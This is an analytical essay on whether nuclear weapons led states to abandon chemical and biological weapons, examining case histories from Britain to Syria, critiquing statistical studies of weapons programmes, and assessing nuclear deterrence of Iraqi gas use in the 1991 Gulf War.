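| Programme | First nuclear device | End of programme | Gap | Source for the end date, and main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British gas | 1952 | 1957 | 5 years | Poor Toulabi; see below |
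| French gas | 1960 | 1988 | 28 years | Poor Toulabi, inferring the date from Mitterrand's speech; research may have lasted until 1993 |
| Chinese gas | 1964 | 1997 or earlier | At most 33 years | Poor Toulabi; nobody has published the date the factories closed |
| Indian gas | 1974 | 1997 | 23 years | Poor Toulabi; the nuclear date is for a test, not a usable weapon |
| South African gas | 1979 | 1993 | 14 years | Poor Toulabi; the president ordered lethal work to stop in 1990 |
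| Soviet germs | 1949 | 1992 | 43 years | Yeltsin's ban; the US government believes that Russia still has a programme |

The date for Britain is when it dumped its last stocks in the Atlantic, but The Independent's *Britain comes clean on nerve gas* dates most of the disposal to 1960. Officials took more than a decade to carry out the 1956 decision in full. The United States took 24 years from Hiroshima to renounce biological weapons and 46 to promise to destroy all its chemical weapons.

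If getting the bomb had prompted states to give up gas, the gaps between the two events should be short and roughly equal. Only Britain's is short, and lack of money set the date there. The end dates vary much less than the gaps, because every other programme with a known end finished between 1988 and 1997. The timing therefore has more to do with the end of the Cold War, the arrival of the Chemical Weapons Convention and, in South Africa and Russia, a change of regime. This agrees with Poor Toulabi's finding that membership of the convention was associated with the end of gas programmes.

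A treaty can explain why states acted in the 1990s, but not why they were willing to ban gas and unwilling to ban nuclear weapons or landmines. Devereaux's argument explains most of this difference. Masks and suits had made gas much less deadly against a good army, and nothing comparable had happened to nuclear weapons. The taboo helps to explain why states gave up gas but kept landmines, which are also cruel.

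The causes also reinforced one another. A government deciding whether to keep gas had to weigh its military value against its cost, the embarrassment of owning it and what other states would offer for giving it up. Protective equipment lowered the military value in any war, while nuclear weapons lowered it mainly for deterring large attacks. The taboo increased the embarrassment, and a treaty offered the elimination of other countries' gas in return. No single cause had to be decisive, because by the 1980s gas was probably worth only a little to the states that had most of it. British officers and French planners still thought it worth paying for, so the theory that gas was useless goes too far, and nuclear arsenals alone did not settle whether to keep it.

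## Did weaker states keep chemical weapons as a poor man's atomic bomb?

The redundancy argument explains the great powers' decisions poorly, but it could still be right about other states. Premise 4 is that states without nuclear weapons kept chemical weapons because they had no better substitute. Many American officials believed this in the 1980s. It is much harder to show that the governments of those states believed it, because most accounts of their motives are guesses by foreigners.

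### Who used the phrase

The idea was first applied to biological weapons. In November 1945, a report for the US Secretary of War warned that many countries, large and small, could develop them without vast spending or huge factories. By 1949, according to Poor Toulabi, popular writers were using the phrase "poor man's atomic bomb" often enough for a reviewer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to criticise it. The phrase caught on among officials and academics in the 1960s, when Egypt was using gas in Yemen and diplomats were negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

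The phrase "poor man's atomic bomb" fits biological weapons better than chemical ones. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that, based on animal tests, 10 grams of anthrax spores, if inhaled, could cause as many casualties as a tonne of nerve agent.

In 1971 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute examined the idea of a "poor man's deterrent". It noted that, to its knowledge, the proposition had never "been voiced by a 'poor man'", and found that some of the people spreading it were American supporters of biological disarmament who wanted to show that further work on germ weapons was against their country's interests. The institute doubted that such a deterrent would work, because poor countries might lack good means of delivery, and a threat to use slow-acting germ weapons might provoke an attack instead of preventing one.

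SIPRI also found governments doing almost the opposite of premise 4. The states without nuclear weapons were nearly unanimous in supporting a ban on chemical and biological weapons, while the two superpowers were delaying the chemical part. One explanation SIPRI gave was an "adding-up effect". A superpower plans for wars all over the world, and a weak case for gas in each of them can add up to a decision to keep it. A small country usually has at most one likely enemy, so it has fewer such cases to add up.

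The warnings became much stronger after Iraq began using gas against Iranian troops in 1983. In February 1985 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told the Senate that more than 15 nations were believed to possess chemical weapons. In 1989 the director of the CIA, William Webster, said that as many as 20 states might be developing them. In 1990 Dick Cheney, by then defence secretary, gave the highest figure, 23 foreign countries with "confirmed or suspected" programmes. A year later he predicted that 30 countries would have chemical weapons by 2000.

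These numbers don't measure the same thing, so together they don't show that gas was spreading steadily. Weinberger counted states thought to have gas, Webster counted states that might be working on it, and Cheney counted states under suspicion. Julian Perry Robinson, who had written with Meselson on chemical disarmament, complained that much of the published work on the subject could not be verified and was useless as a source. Even an accurate count would show only which states wanted gas, not whether they wanted it in place of a nuclear weapon.

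### What Rafsanjani said

In 1988 a politician from a state without nuclear weapons finally voiced the idea. Ali Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of Iran's parliament, told its members that chemical and biological weapons were "poor man's atomic bombs" and easy to produce, and that Iran should at least consider them for its defence. He called their use inhuman but said the war with Iraq had taught Iranians that "international laws are only scraps of paper", as translated in FAS's *Iranian NBC Policy, Capabilities, and Employment Options*.

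The last part changes the meaning a good deal. Iraq had been breaking the Geneva Protocol for years, and other governments had done little about it. Rafsanjani's complaint was that the law had failed to protect Iran from gas, so he may have wanted Iranian gas to deter Iraqi gas. Poor Toulabi reads him this way, and other evidence supports the reading. Iran's representative at the United Nations said in 1987 that if the attacks did not stop, Iran would retaliate in kind and announce it, according to NTI's *Iran Chemical Overview*. Iran Watch's *Offensive Chemical Warfare Programs in the Middle East* (1990) concludes that the programme was probably meant to answer Iraqi gas and deter more of it.

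Rafsanjani sometimes had more than Iraq in mind. In 1987 he told the chemical warfare units of the Revolutionary Guards that Muslims needed a deterrent against the arsenal of "world blasphemy", and in another speech he said Iran should be equipped to use chemical weapons offensively as well as defensively. We therefore can't tell what he meant from his words alone.

What Iran did after the war is better evidence. It later declared that it had made 24 tonnes of mustard in 1987 and 1988, that after the ceasefire it had reversed its decision to develop chemical weapons, and that it had destroyed the last of its stock by February 1992. At the American planning rate of 8 tons a day for a division, 24 tonnes would have lasted about three days. American intelligence agencies claimed for years that Iran had far more, up to several thousand tons, but they became less sure from 2003 and then mostly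 stopped mentioning a stockpile. If Iran's declaration is roughly true, it gave up gas when the war with Iraq was over, although it still had no nuclear weapons and regarded the United States and Israel as enemies. We would expect this from a state that wanted gas for retaliation in kind.

### Egypt and the Paris conference

Egypt is a better candidate. Most accounts trace its interest in gas to Israel's efforts to get nuclear weapons in the 1950s and early 1960s. They infer this link largely from the dates, and Egypt's only known use of gas was in Yemen, in a war that had nothing to do with Israel.

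Mohammed Heikal, a journalist close to President Gamal Abdel Nasser, gives the nearest thing to an inside account of Egypt's programme, relying on an unnamed former manager. Poor Toulabi finds the account plausible but cannot confirm it. According to Heikal, scientists at an insecticide factory outside Cairo learned to make mustard in 1962 or 1963, and by the 1973 war with Israel they had shells and bombs filled with sarin and VX. Egypt's leaders decided not to use them and closed the programme after the war. The factory's chemical weapons branch reopened in 1981 because Iraq offered it a $12 million contract, but President Anwar Sadat later ordered it to stop.

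That history fits premise 4 badly. Israel probably had nuclear weapons by 1973, so it was an odd time for Egypt to close the programme if gas was its answer to them. But American newspapers reported after the war that Egypt's leaders were considering nerve gas to deter Israel, and Egyptian officials have publicly raised the possibility several times since.

Egypt's diplomacy is much better documented. At the Paris conference of January 1989, Arab governments argued that chemical disarmament had to be linked to nuclear disarmament. They objected to giving up gas, or the right to make it, while Israel kept nuclear weapons. The conference's final declaration condemned the use of gas but did not make that link. Developing countries in general did not insist on the link either. A commentary published with Sussex-Harvard's *News Chronology December 1988 through March 1989* described them as hopeful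 about an early and complete ban.

In 1990 Egypt proposed a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It has refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention unless Israel joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unofficially, Egypt has held that some states may need a chemical deterrent until everyone disarms.

This is good evidence that Israel's nuclear weapons keep Egypt outside the treaty, but weaker evidence that Egypt has any gas. SIPRI pointed out that a state hoping to deter with gas must let its enemy know it has some, or at least hint at it convincingly. But Egypt's ambassador in Geneva formally declared in 1988 that his country did not produce or stockpile chemical weapons. Two years later Egypt reported on a trial inspection of one of its civilian plants. It again denied having chemical weapons, but noted that the plant could make "chemical weapons of all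 kinds". That may have been a hint, or a warning about how hard inspection would be. Poor Toulabi tentatively classes Egypt since 1974 as a state that works on gas without holding any. Refusing to sign lets Egypt keep the option of making gas and a bargaining position against Israel, without paying for a stockpile.

### Syria

Outsiders usually explain Syria's programme by three setbacks: its defeat by Israel in 1973, Egypt's separate peace with Israel in 1979, and Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982, which showed how badly the Syrian air force was outmatched. Poor Toulabi dates the programme from 1979 and the first Syrian-made weapons from 1986, but says both dates are uncertain. All three setbacks would have made Syria feel its conventional weakness. Missiles with nerve gas might have made up for poor aircraft as well as for the lack of a nuclear weapon, so the programme might have made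 sense even against an Israel without nuclear weapons.

Bashar al-Assad, who succeeded his father as president in 2000, did link Syria's chemical weapons to Israel's nuclear weapons himself. In a 2004 interview with the Daily Telegraph, he came close to admitting that Syria had chemical weapons and said it would not give them up unless Israel gave up its nuclear arsenal. In July 2012, during the civil war, his foreign ministry said Syria would use chemical weapons only against outside aggression. In October 2013 he told the Lebanese newspaper Al-Akhbar that the weapons had been meant as a bargaining chip for Israel's nuclear disarmament. He also said Syria had stopped making them in 1997 because conventional weapons, particularly missiles, had become more important.

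This is direct evidence of the motive Assad claimed, which we lack for most states. But he had good reason to talk about Israel, since a deterrent against a nuclear-armed enemy is easier to justify than gas for use against one's own people, and his forces did use gas on Syrian towns.

By the time of the Al-Akhbar interview, Assad had agreed to surrender the weapons. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed many civilians in August 2013, the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Assad joined the Convention under American and Russian pressure to avoid the airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Israel had conceded nothing, and Syria still had no nuclear weapon or other replacement for its gas. But the gas had given a much stronger country a reason to attack, so keeping it openly looked more dangerous than handing it over.

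He did not hand over everything. Syria had declared 26 locations, and inspectors came to suspect about 100 more, Newsday reported in May 2026. From 2014, the OPCW could not confirm that the declaration was complete, according to UN Geneva (2026).

The government that replaced Assad in December 2024 has been far more helpful. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that by June 2026 it had arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW said in The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered* that Syrian teams working with the inspectors had found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, as well as ingredients for sarin. The OPCW's director-general said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) that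 in August the OPCW had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. On 26 November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW supervision, according to the state news agency's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

The chemical weapons Assad kept hidden look better suited to the civil war than to deterring a nuclear power. Some of the rockets were the short-range type that hit the Damascus suburbs in 2013, which are of little use against Israeli cities. The aircraft bombs could in theory have been for Israel, but Syrian aircraft were unlikely to get through its air defences. The weapons found may be unrepresentative, however, because Israel bombed known chemical sites after Assad fell, and the ambassador told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect ever to have a completely accurate declaration.

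### Iraq and Libya

Saddam Hussein's threats in April 1990 are probably the clearest case of a leader presenting chemical weapons as an answer to nuclear weapons. He said that Iraq had binary chemical weapons and would use them against anyone who threatened it with an atomic bomb. He also threatened to burn half of Israel if it attacked Iraq.

It is less clear that Iraq got its gas for that purpose. Iraq decided to produce and deploy chemical weapons in 1981, during the first year of a long war with Iran, and it used them against Iranian troops and later Iraqi Kurds. Israel had bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, so gas could also have been meant as a replacement, but the threat to Israel came nine years later, when the stockpile already existed. By then Iraq was also working secretly on nuclear weapons, so Saddam evidently did not think gas was a good enough substitute.

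Little is known about why Libya wanted gas. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had a plant built at Rabta in the 1980s with the help of a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie. The plant seems to have begun limited production in 1989. Libya later declared 23 tons of mustard, slightly less than Iran's total. That was too little to seriously threaten a nuclear power, though Gaddafi may have hoped for more.

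In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya agreed to give up both its chemical weapons and its unfinished nuclear programme. In return, it wanted normal relations with the West and an end to sanctions. Gaddafi therefore gave up the supposed substitute for a nuclear bomb along with any chance of building one. He may have feared being invaded, as Iraq had been that spring, but he did not need another weapon to replace his chemical ones. In 2011, after his fall, Libya's transitional government declared a few hundred more filled chemical munitions. Poor Toulabi doubts that they were militarily significant and cannot say whether Gaddafi had hidden them on purpose.

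### What happens when a weak state gets the bomb

Premise 4 also implies that a state should lose interest in gas once it has nuclear weapons. Israel is a good test because its leaders seem to have thought of gas as a stopgap. In 1955 David Ben-Gurion, then defence minister, began work on both nuclear and chemical weapons as weapons of last resort. Nuclear weapons would take many years, so he ordered a crash programme to produce chemical weapons before another war with Egypt. Poor Toulabi relies here on the historian Avner Cohen, who describes the aim as "a cheap non-conventional capability". This is better evidence for the poor man's atomic bomb than anything from the Arab states, although Americans seldom had Israel in mind when they used the phrase.

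Israel probably had its first nuclear devices by 1967, but it doesn't seem to have given up chemical weapons at that point. In 1983 American intelligence agencies believed they had identified a probable nerve-agent plant and a storage site in the Negev desert. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but has not ratified it. It neither confirms nor denies having chemical weapons, so it may have got rid of them quietly.

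North Korea is poorer and more isolated, and from 1958 to 1991 it faced American nuclear weapons based in South Korea. Kim Il-sung, its first leader, called in 1961 for "strengthening of chemical warfare knowledge", and in 1980 he reportedly told a party military committee that the country had succeeded in making poison gas. Neither remark shows that he saw gas as a replacement for nuclear weapons.

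Estimates of North Korea's chemical weapons were very inconsistent. In 1979 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought North Korea could defend itself against gas but not use it. In 1985 South Korea's defence minister said the North was making 14 tons a year and already had 250 tons. At that rate, production would have started by about 1967. Toulabi settles on 1989 for a real production capability, mainly from later American reports.

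North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and has since built a nuclear arsenal. It denies having chemical weapons, has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and has never let inspectors in. South Korea's defence ministry has long estimated the North's stock at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes, and still gave that range in 2023. The estimate may be unchanged because North Korea kept its stock, or because South Korea had no new information. In 2017 two women smeared VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the leader's half-brother, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. The United States blamed North Korea. The murder suggests that North Korea could still obtain a nerve agent eleven years after its first nuclear test, though the killing required only a tiny amount.

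Either of two reasons could explain why North Korea has not visibly given up its chemical weapons since building nuclear ones. Nuclear weapons may deter an invasion, but gas could still hamper South Korean and American troops. It may also be cheaper to store old shells than to destroy them.

South Korea did the opposite. It declared its chemical weapons after joining the Convention in 1997 and finished destroying them in 2008, although it had no nuclear weapons and the North's presumed stockpile was just across the border. It is so secretive about the programme that the OPCW has had to call it "an unnamed state party". A defender of premise 4 could say that South Korea had a substitute in American protection, which includes a nuclear guarantee, much as Britain had relied on American gas. That protection may well have made disarmament easier. But North Korea has nuclear weapons and has shown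 no sign of giving up gas, so whether a state has the bomb is a poor guide to whether it will keep chemical weapons.

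## What do statistical studies of weapons programmes show?

Anyone can make the idea of a "poor man's atomic bomb" look true or false by picking the right countries. A statistical study guards against this by comparing all the countries that have nuclear weapons with all those that don't. Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, were the first to do this for chemical and biological weapons, and concluded that states lose interest in both once they have nuclear weapons. Poor Toulabi later repeated their analysis with his own data and got a different result. Much of the disagreement about chemical weapons comes from how the two studies counted two or three countries.

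### Country-years and hazard ratios

Horowitz and Narang recorded whether each country had, or was seeking, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in each year from 1945 to 2000. They treated each country-year, meaning one country in one year, as a separate observation. They then estimated how likely a country without a chemical weapons programme was to start one in a given year.

The results are hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 for states with a nuclear-armed ally, for example, would mean that they were twice as likely to start a programme in any given year as otherwise similar states without one. A ratio of 0.5 would mean they were half as likely, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

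Weapons programmes rarely start. Poor Toulabi lists 14 dated starts in roughly 7,000 country-years, or about one per 500 country-years. A hazard ratio of 8 would raise the yearly chance of a start from 0.2 percent to 1.6 percent, and the chance over ten years from about 2 percent to about 15 percent.

Horowitz and Narang found that states seeking nuclear weapons were much more likely to start a chemical weapons programme. The ratio was 8.0 in a model that included only the three kinds of weapon, and 4.8 in one that also controlled for national income, land borders, nuclear-armed allies, domestic unrest and the Chemical Weapons Convention. For states that already had nuclear weapons, the ratio was almost zero.

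They concluded that states tend to seek these weapons together, but that a state with the bomb becomes less interested in the others and in some cases is "even willing to give them up". That is roughly what premise 4 predicts. (Poor Toulabi at one point gives their conclusion as the opposite, apparently by a slip, but he later quotes them as calling their results "remarkably consistent" with the idea of a poor man's atomic bomb.)

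The ratio for nuclear possession in the simpler model was 0.000000137, which seems to mean only that no nuclear-armed state in these data ever started a chemical weapons programme. Statistical software produces ratios this small when no member of a group does what is being studied. Taken literally, the ratio would mean that nuclear weapons made a state seven million times less likely to start a chemical programme, an effect nobody could measure with fewer than 200 countries.

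### States that could not start

Poor Toulabi attributes this result to survivorship bias. In the 2014 data, the nuclear powers already had gas when they got the bomb, and most kept it long afterwards. A state that already has gas cannot start to seek it, so these states had dropped out of the comparison.

In a hypothetical example, four countries with gas acquire nuclear weapons and keep both for ten years. Other countries spend a total of 60 country-years with neither weapon, and three of them start gas programmes in that time. The nuclear states could not start one in any of their 40 country-years because they already had gas. An analyst who counts starts will therefore find none among the nuclear states and three among the rest, and may conclude that the bomb removes the desire for gas, even though none of the nuclear states gave it up.

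If the data included a fifth nuclear state that had already scrapped its chemical weapons and then went ten years without starting a new programme, the estimated ratio would still be zero. Those ten years would be real but weak evidence that the bomb makes a difference. The non-nuclear countries started a programme about once every 20 country-years, and at that rate the fifth state would have a 60 percent chance of going ten years without a start even if the bomb had no effect.

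Britain was somewhat like the fifth state. Poor Toulabi writes that only countries without nuclear weapons contributed to the estimate. That seems a little too strong, because Britain had the bomb and had given up its gas by 1957. Neither dataset counts Britain's 1963 decision to acquire gas again as the start of a pursuit. It arguably qualifies under Poor Toulabi's own rule, which says that a state begins to pursue a weapon when its leaders decide on a programme to produce it. If even one start by a nuclear-armed state had been counted, the ratio would no longer have been near zero.

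### Which programmes existed?

The other objections concern the data. Horowitz and Narang released three versions: the tables in their article, those in an online supplement, and the file they used for the calculations. According to Poor Toulabi, the file had different dates for seven countries and left out the programmes of seven more. The omissions included the chemical weapons programmes of France and South Africa, which both also had nuclear weapons. This was careless, but it did not produce the main result. When he repeated the calculations with the dates printed in the article, the ratios for chemical weapons supported much the same conclusion.

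Poor Toulabi also doubted that many of the programmes had existed. Horowitz and Narang listed 33 states that had sought chemical weapons and 31 that had possessed them. Poor Toulabi's lists cover ten more years but include only 17 states that had sought them and 18 that had possessed them. He removed 20 countries from Horowitz and Narang's list of states that had sought the weapons, including Chad, Laos, Peru and Sweden.

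In their 2014 study, Horowitz and Narang preferred American government information when sources disagreed, because they presumed it drew on intelligence. For several countries, their main or only source was a table that the Office of Technology Assessment had compiled from earlier publications, with a warning that it was not authoritative. They listed Angola as seeking chemical weapons, although one of their sources reported little sign that it had any significant offensive capability of its own. They listed Iraq as having chemical weapons until 2000, although the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991. Horowitz and Narang marked some of their cases as doubtful but kept them in the calculations.

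Part of the evidence that China still had chemical weapons in the 1990s was that its chemical industry could have made them quickly. If researchers infer a programme from a country's industry or its enemies, and then test whether industry and enemies lead to programmes, their results will partly reflect their own assumptions.

The table gives the hazard ratios for starting a chemical programme, with the simpler model first and the fuller one second.

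| Data on programmes | State has nuclear weapons | State is seeking nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 study, original file | Almost 0; almost 0 | 8.0; 4.8 |
| 2014 study, printed tables | Almost 0; almost 0 | 5.7; 5.0 |
| New dataset | 2.4; 1.4 | 3.1; 3.0 |

None of the four ratios in the bottom row is statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. Toulabi's re-test removes the evidence for an effect but doesn't show that there is none, so he goes too far in calling it "strong evidence" against the idea that chemical weapons are the poor man's atomic bomb. His standard errors imply 95 percent ranges for nuclear possession of roughly 0.6 to 9 in the simpler model and 0.2 to 11 in the fuller one. In the fuller model, nuclear weapons might have cut the risk of starting a gas programme by four-fifths or multiplied it by about 11.

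The 20 doubtful programmes also matter less to this change than it might seem. Removing countries such as Chad and Peru cannot create starts among nuclear-armed states, and without such starts the ratio would have stayed near zero. The change must come from starts that Poor Toulabi added, and only two of those, South Africa in 1981 and France in 1988, seem to involve nuclear-armed states. The French start is only the research that continued after France gave up its stock. Poor Toulabi codes this research as a new period of pursuit, which is odd because France was abandoning chemical weapons. Without France, the new estimate would depend on South Africa alone.

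His summary of the re-test also slightly oversimplifies the results. He writes that neither having nor seeking nuclear weapons had a significant effect on the pursuit of chemical or biological weapons. But in his simpler model for biological weapons, states seeking nuclear weapons were 2.6 times as likely to start a programme, a significant difference.

Neither study gives much support to the "poor man" part of the idea. If gas were a cheap substitute for states that could not afford the bomb, poorer countries should have been more likely to start programmes. Neither found a clear link between income per person and starting one.

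Later work has looked at leaders rather than countries. *Who Pursues the Bomb?* (Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues, 2024) examined where heads of government between 1945 and 2000 had studied. Those who had studied in a Western nuclear power were more likely to seek nuclear weapons once in office, but less likely to seek chemical or biological ones. The paper's explanation is that students in such countries see the advantages of nuclear status and absorb the taboo against gas. Leaders who studied in America, Britain or France may already have differed from others, so the cause is uncertain. But if the pattern is real, leaders did not treat gas just as a cheaper substitute for nuclear weapons.

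### Who gave gas up?

All these regressions predict who starts a programme, while the redundancy argument is about who gives one up. The United States and the Soviet Union both had chemical weapons before 1945, so their decisions to disarm could not affect the results.

Poor Toulabi also studied endings, using a method called Qualitative Comparative Analysis. He recorded conditions for each case, such as whether the state had a nuclear-armed rival, was protected by its own or an ally's nuclear weapons, or experienced serious unrest or a change of regime. He then looked for conditions, or combinations of them, that reliably came with a given outcome. A condition is sufficient for an outcome if every case with the condition also has the outcome. Several conditions can each be sufficient for the same outcome, which suits this subject because governments had different reasons for doing the same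 thing.

Toulabi also used the method to study why states acquired chemical weapons. In the years before the Convention, one combination of conditions associated with acquisition was a nuclear-armed rival and little unrest at home. It covered Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Libya and Syria. This result is awkward for his argument because it fits the idea that chemical weapons are the poor man's atomic bomb. He sets it aside because these states also faced rivals with chemical weapons or stronger conventional forces, and their histories suggest that those rivals mattered more. He is probably right, but his evidence comes from the histories, because the conditions occurred together and the method could not separate them.

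He had 14 cases for the end of chemical possession. Ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention was sufficient in five: China, India, Libya, South Korea and the United States. A change of regime was sufficient in another four: Myanmar, Rhodesia, South Africa and Yugoslavia. Other combinations of conditions covered France and Egypt. Nuclear weapons played no part in any of these routes.

Nuclear weapons did appear in the routes by which Britain and France stopped seeking biological weapons and the United States gave up its own. This fits the American papers of 1969, in which officials accepted the redundancy argument for biological weapons but not for chemical ones. The evidence is thin, though, because only two countries in the dataset gave up biological weapons they already had.

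The results do not explain why three states gave up chemical weapons: Iran in 1991, South Africa, which disposed of a wartime stock in 1946, and Britain in 1957. The failure to explain Britain is a serious gap because Britain is the best case for the redundancy argument.

The finding about the Convention is less informative than it looks, because ratifying the Convention is nearly the same as the outcome being measured. Poor Toulabi counts a state as having ended possession once it declares its stock and puts it under international supervision for destruction, and the Convention requires members to do this.

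The comparison also made it easy for the treaty to pass the test. He compared endings with beginnings, and every dated beginning came before the Convention opened for signature in 1993, so any condition that existed only after that date would have looked sufficient for an ending. The condition "the year is 1997 or later" would have picked out the same five countries. Russia might have been a counterexample, since it ratified the Convention in 1997 and he codes it as still possessing chemical weapons in 2010. But he analysed only beginnings and endings, so a country he coded as continuing was not among the cases.

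Governments had often decided to give up chemical weapons before they joined the treaty, as the United States and Libya had. But a treaty can influence governments before they join it. Bush made his 1991 promise partly to speed up the negotiations, and France had tied its own renunciation to the treaty. The prospect of a common ban may have helped cause these decisions, even though ratification came too late to do so.

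A better test of the redundancy argument would compare states that already had gas, to see whether those with nuclear weapons were more likely to give it up in a given year. Poor Toulabi's dates can be combined with the dates when each state had nuclear weapons for a rough version of this test. Excluding Canada, which got rid of a wartime stock in 1946, 18 states had gas at some time from 1946 to 2010. By 2010, six of the nine that had nuclear weapons at some point had given up gas, compared with eight of the nine that never had nuclear weapons.

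The yearly rates show the same pattern. In about 250 country-years of states holding both gas and nuclear weapons, gas possession ended five times, or once in 50 years. Where the dates are known, states without nuclear weapons gave up gas seven times in about 120 country-years, or once in 17. These include South Africa, which had already dismantled its nuclear weapons. This excludes four programmes with no known starting date. Even if all four had been running since 1946, the rate for states without nuclear weapons would be about once in 29 years.

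If nuclear weapons allowed states to give up gas, the states that had them should have done so sooner, but on these dates they took longer. These figures do not show that nuclear weapons made states keep gas, because other factors could explain why non-nuclear states gave it up sooner. Many of their programmes were small, Iraq lost a war, and the governments of Rhodesia and Yugoslavia were about to disappear.

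## Did nuclear threats deter gas attacks once the great powers had no gas?

If nuclear weapons replaced gas, they should have taken over its role in deterring gas attacks. In 1969 officials could only guess whether they would. The record since 1991 offers more evidence, but it is hard to interpret. In one important case no gas attack occurred, and nobody can be sure why. In others, gas was used against people whom no nuclear power had promised to protect.

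### The warning to Iraq

On 9 January 1991, six days before a UN deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait, James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. Baker brought a letter from President Bush to Saddam Hussein, reproduced in Fitzwater (1991), *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter*. Bush warned Saddam against using chemical or biological weapons, wrecking Kuwait's oil industry and sponsoring terrorism. He wrote that the American people would "demand the strongest possible response", but did not mention nuclear weapons. Aziz refused to deliver the letter.

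Baker went further in person, telling Aziz that if Iraq used such weapons, Americans would want vengeance and the aim of the war would grow from freeing Kuwait to removing the Iraqi regime. He later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that a gas attack could bring tactical nuclear retaliation, as Sagan (2000) recounts in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*.

This was a bluff. At Camp David in December, Bush had decided not to answer Iraqi gas with nuclear or chemical weapons. He and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote in their memoirs that nobody at the meeting suggested a nuclear reply. Cheney did ask Pentagon planners how many tactical nuclear weapons it would take to destroy a division of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, and analysts reportedly answered seventeen. But Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, dismissed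 the idea, according to *Iraq versus the United States*, a book chapter that draws on Iraqi records captured in 2003. The bluff was also poorly hidden, since the Los Angeles Times had quoted military officials in October 1990 as saying that there were no plans to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used gas.

Iraq had often used gas against Iran and still had a large stock. But it used none when it fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, or even as it lost Kuwait.

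### Why Saddam held back

Several senior Iraqis later credited the nuclear threat with deterring Iraq from using gas. Wafiq al-Samarrai, the head of military intelligence, said that he and others had told Saddam the Americans would respond to a gas attack with nuclear weapons. Sagan gives reasons to distrust such accounts. Iraq could win sympathy by presenting itself as the victim of nuclear threats, and Saddam could more easily tell his commanders that he was saving the country from a nuclear attack than admit that he feared losing power. Iraq also set fire to the oil fields and ordered terrorist attacks, two of the three things Bush had warned against.

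The captured records are better evidence because they show what Iraqi leaders said among themselves. Aziz warned in November 1990 that using gas would give the Americans "an excuse for a nuclear attack". He said this two months before Baker's warning, so he cannot have got the idea from it. The government also acted as if it took the danger seriously. A committee studied what a 20-kiloton bomb would do to Baghdad, and in December the authorities held a large evacuation drill in one of the city's suburbs. The commander of the Republican Guard later said that his troops had spread out partly for fear of American Pershing nuclear missiles in Saudi Arabia, though there is no evidence that any were there.

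But Saddam seems to have feared a nuclear strike whether or not he used gas. The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) reports that David Palkki, then deputy director of the archive that held the captured records, said Saddam thought the invasion of Kuwait alone might provoke one. That fear would have given him less reason to hold back. Palkki made a similar point about Baker's threat to remove the regime, since Saddam had long believed that Washington wanted to do so. Palkki also doubted that technical problems explained Iraq's restraint. In January 1991 Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programmes, told Saddam that the chemical and biological weapons were ready.

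Buch and Sagan (2013), in *Why Saddam never used chemical arms*, argue that Saddam was saving his gas to deter the Americans and Israelis from using unconventional weapons and to stop the coalition from marching on Baghdad. In mid-January he told his advisers that he would use it only if there was "a great necessity". After his capture he said Iraq had not used chemical weapons because its sovereignty had not been threatened. The coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, and Saddam concluded that his own deterrent had worked.

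The evidence about Baker's warning is contradictory, and it comes from Baker and Saddam, who both had reputations to protect. According to Isegoria's *Saddam Hussein feared a U.S. nuclear strike during the Gulf War*, Baker said in 2010 that Saddam had recalled the substance of the warning after his capture. But Buch and Sagan report that Saddam told his interrogators he did not know the threats had anything to do with chemical weapons.

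Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, concluded from the captured records that American and Israeli deterrence did very little to stop Iraq from using these weapons against Israel. That may be right about the threats made in January, but given what Aziz said in November, it seems to understate the effect of the American arsenal itself. Iraqi leaders most likely feared a nuclear reply to gas before anyone threatened one, and this was probably one of several reasons they kept the gas for an emergency. If the coalition had gone on to Baghdad, the same fear might not have stopped Iraq from using it.

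The case is also an imperfect test of whether nuclear weapons can replace gas, because the United States still had nearly all of its gas in 1991. Bush had ruled out using it, but Iraq did not know that, and Saddam hoped his own gas would deter an American gas attack, among other things.

### The commitment trap

Baker called the American position "calculated ambiguity", a name that remained in use. Under this policy, officials threaten a terrible response to a chemical or biological attack without saying whether it would be nuclear. The policy mattered more once the United States had promised to destroy its chemical weapons, because the country could no longer threaten to retaliate with gas.

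Sagan argues that such a threat creates a "commitment trap". An enemy deciding whether to believe a nuclear threat can estimate most of what matters in advance, including the interests at stake, the president's general reputation and the harm from any counter-attack. The threat adds only the damage to the president's reputation if he fails to carry it out, so it can deter only by making him more likely to use nuclear weapons.

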